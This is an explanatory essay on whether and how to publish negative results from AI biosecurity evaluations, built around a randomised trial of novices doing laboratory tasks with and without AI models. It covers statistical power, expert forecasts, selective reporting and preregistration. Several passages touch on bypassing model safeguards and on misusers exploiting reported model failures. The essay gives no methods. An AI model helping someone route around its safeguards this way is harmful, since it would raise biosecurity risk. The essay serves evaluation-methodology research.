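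To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success on a "typical" laboratory task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the models may also have had no effect or slightly reduced the chance of success.

#### What the trial excludes

The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for novices using these models. When the researchers planned it, they assumed that 40.4% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 18.8% of those without. If the true rate with models had been 40%, it would have been extremely unlikely for only four of the 77 people with models to succeed. Even the top of the confidence interval, 2.62 times the rate without models, corresponds to a completion rate of only about 17%.

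But the researchers could easily have missed a smaller effect. They calculated that, at the low success rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard calculation, each group would need more than 500 people for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

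Whether the trial was big enough therefore depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that safety researchers might worry about. The upper end of the confidence interval is well below that, so the result is reassuring by this standard, but it is inconclusive for a regulator who worries about a doubling.

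Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers specify a range of effects too small to matter before a study starts, then use an equivalence test to check whether the result falls within it. A significant equivalence test supports a claim that any uplift is small, whereas a finding of "no significant difference" does not. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an advantage from using models, not to demonstrate equivalence.

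Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to require before announcing an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) requires *p* below 0.005 for new claims that AI has an effect, because false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes, because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more negative results that readers could mistake for evidence of safety. If researchers publish the estimate and its interval, readers can apply whichever standard suits their decision.

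A much larger trial would still have other limits. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real misuser would have to obtain. It tested novices, not experts, and didn't ask anyone to carry out a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

A lack of uplift also doesn't rule out danger. Five novices completed all three core tasks using only the internet. More than half of the internet-only group grew the cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

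### Results from computer tests and newer models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with Active Site's, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

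Models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On SecureBio's virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The result of a study of novices therefore depends on both how much a model could help and how well the novices use it. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, though a picture might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong.

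In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine the DNA task. Active Site had counted 56 people with access to models as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task. This seemed to show that a lack of practical skill had stopped most of them.

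The notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Others used the wrong method. By their final attempt, only 29 people had a combination that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. Some who used the wrong pieces might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so the true rate could be lower.

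According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the mid-2025 models often gave bad advice at this stage, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They think a new trial could find more uplift, which seems reasonable. But they checked the models' advice and didn't have novices use the new models. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

### The case for publishing

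The trial's results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of people with access to AI models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

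Without a published result, these forecasts would have remained the best available estimates, and nobody would have known that the virologists were less accurate than people without expertise in virology. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking might not hold for other studies. Still, a developer that relies on expert opinion to judge a model has good reason to want such checks.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a sensible response to one trial of novices. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates in case a later trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, and the median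 for that scenario was 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought such trials were relevant to the risk, but far from the only thing that mattered.

Negative results can also correct a public record made up mostly of alarming findings. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists reasons why AI researchers seldom publish negative results: journals may reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them. By contrast, tests on which models beat experts are quick to run and easy to report. The Active Site trial showed that high scores on such tests don't translate directly into success in a laboratory, which readers couldn't have learned from the scores alone.

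#### False reassurance

Publishing a negative result can also make people complacent. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on a would-be attacker's lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Someone who read only the trial's headline result might well conclude that models are harmless and that the need for experience is a dependable barrier.

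Withholding the trial's results wouldn't have prevented that mistake. The belief that novices can't do laboratory work is much older than the trial, which supplied some of the best evidence against it. The trial also gave Rodriguez and colleagues the records they needed to show that bad advice from models was part of the problem. Because a negative result can falsely reassure readers, researchers have a strong reason to state near the top of the paper what their result doesn't exclude.

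#### Results that go out of date

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the researchers added two of them. When they published the results in February 2026, all the tested models were at least six months old. A reader could fairly ask why anyone should spend $1.9 million to learn about models that people will soon stop using.

The trial is worth publishing partly because new model releases won't change the control group's result. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone. Now researchers have an estimate of 6.6%. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, explains that this baseline would make it easier to interpret a later trial that found, say, a 15-point improvement.

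Other researchers can also use the baseline to avoid planning a trial that is too small. Active Site recruited about 75 people for each group because it expected many more of them to succeed. A team repeating the trial with the same tasks would now know that it needs more people, more time or an outcome that more people could reach. The record of steps completed was much more informative than the final outcome. People with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

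Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months alongside the quicker tests that developers use for each release. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is fairly cheap. Finding staff is harder, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Righetti accepts that this schedule works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. They can't do that once an open-weight model is released, so they need the evidence beforehand.

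Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift from a new model from how test scores related to uplift in older ones. Researchers could then save human trials for occasional checks and for models with worrying predictions. But this would work only if researchers had also published the old trials that found no uplift, because predictions based only on trials that found an uplift would be too high.

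#### Telling misusers what doesn't work

A detailed report of a model's failure may help someone work around it. If evaluators write that a model gives bad advice at one step, someone who wants to misuse the model could ask a person about that step and trust the model with the rest. Negative findings carry this risk as well as positive ones, and the risk grows with the amount of detail.

This objection often justifies removing details from a negative report, but rarely withholding the result. An evaluator can report that a model failed 300 attempts, and describe how hard the evaluator tried to get it to succeed, without explaining where each attempt went wrong. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. Active Site asked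 a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks before it published.

### Selective publication

Journals and newspapers generally prefer studies that find an effect. Suppose 20 teams each test a model that gives no uplift, at the usual 5% significance level. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will find a significant uplift by luck. That team will probably find it easiest to publish, and readers who see only its paper will think the model is dangerous.

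A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive. Suppose the model doubles a novice's odds of success, and the developer runs three trials the size of Active Site's. Each trial has only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, so there is a 95% chance that at least one finds no significant effect. The developer could publish that trial alone without saying anything false. It could also run just one small trial, which would probably find no significant effect.

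*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about attempts to defeat models' safeguards. Researchers like to publish successful new attacks, while failed attacks and failed attempts to repeat earlier results may never appear. It concludes that neither academic papers on attacks nor developers' safety reports are an unbiased sample. Combining them doesn't remove the bias, because nobody knows how much is missing from either.

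McCaslin and colleagues describe how a developer can choose which results to include in a single report. For instance, it may publish only scores from a model with its safeguards on, so that the model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. They compare this with the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

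Active Site's trial had safeguards against this, but the board that authorised publication included a representative of one of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. Funders had no authority over the design, and nothing suggests that the forum affected the result. But the developers had little reason to object to publishing a result that made their models look less dangerous. An evaluator that wanted to avoid any doubt could exclude funders from the decision and promise in advance to publish whatever it found.

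#### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers have the same problem with drug trials. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), scientists developed trial registries, preregistration and registered reports partly because so many negative results went unpublished. Researchers use a registry to record that a trial is starting and what it will measure, so others can notice if no results appear. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the outcome.

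Active Site registered its trial before participants began work, and registered its plan for analysing the data before the researchers learned who had been in which group. It later lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success, but did so before the researchers knew which results belonged to which group, and it disclosed the change. Readers therefore have less reason to suspect that the researchers changed the standard to favour one group.

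*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't disclose the outcomes. If a developer registered ten tests and published three, readers would know that seven were missing but not what they found.

In a public registry, an entry for a test of an unreleased model could reveal a trade secret or a dangerous test method. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes run a secure registry with limited access, where independent reviewers examine each plan before the researchers collect data. An auditor could then check whether the published report matched the plan.

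The institute could also tell the public how many tests each developer had registered, completed and reported, without describing any of them. If a developer had completed 12 tests of biological capability and reported four, readers would know to treat those four with caution. The American institute might be a poor host for such a registry, since officials have told it to stop issuing public reports.

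### What a negative report should state

A reader needs at least six facts to judge a negative result. The table shows them for Active Site's trial.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model may succeed | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series. GPT-5 from 7 August, Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August |
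| Access | Refusals and filters can look like a lack of ability | Safety classifiers off; use during laboratory sessions only |
| Elicitation effort | A low score may come from poor use of the model | Four hours of general training; participants wrote their own prompts |
| Number of trials | Few trials leave a wide range of possible rates | 77 people with models and 76 without; nine completed the core tasks |
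| Smallest detectable effect | A small study can miss a dangerous effect | 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success, 73% for tripled odds |
| Date | Models and users both improve | Tests from 26 June to 22 August 2025; results in February 2026 |

Hong and colleagues provide all of this, which makes their paper unusually easy to assess. But they should have put the trial's chances of detecting an effect next to the main result, rather than in their discussion of its limitations. The abstract gives the two completion rates and says that the difference wasn't significant, so someone who reads only the abstract won't learn that the trial would probably have missed a doubling.

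McCaslin and colleagues would also have the report state what result would have shown that the model had the dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators chose that threshold before testing. Without that statement, a developer can choose the threshold after seeing the score.

An evaluator who tests a model on its own can use the same list, replacing the smallest detectable effect with the upper bound on the success rate.

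*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting a trial's main finding without claiming too much. It covers who took part, what access they had, the size of the effect, the comparison group, the length of the study and how far the result applies. For Active Site's trial, a summary along those lines could read:

A trial gave people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks of access to either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. The group with AI models completed three core laboratory tasks at an estimated 0.79 times the rate of the internet-only group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial had a good chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but would probably have missed a doubling. It did not test experts or models released after August 2025.
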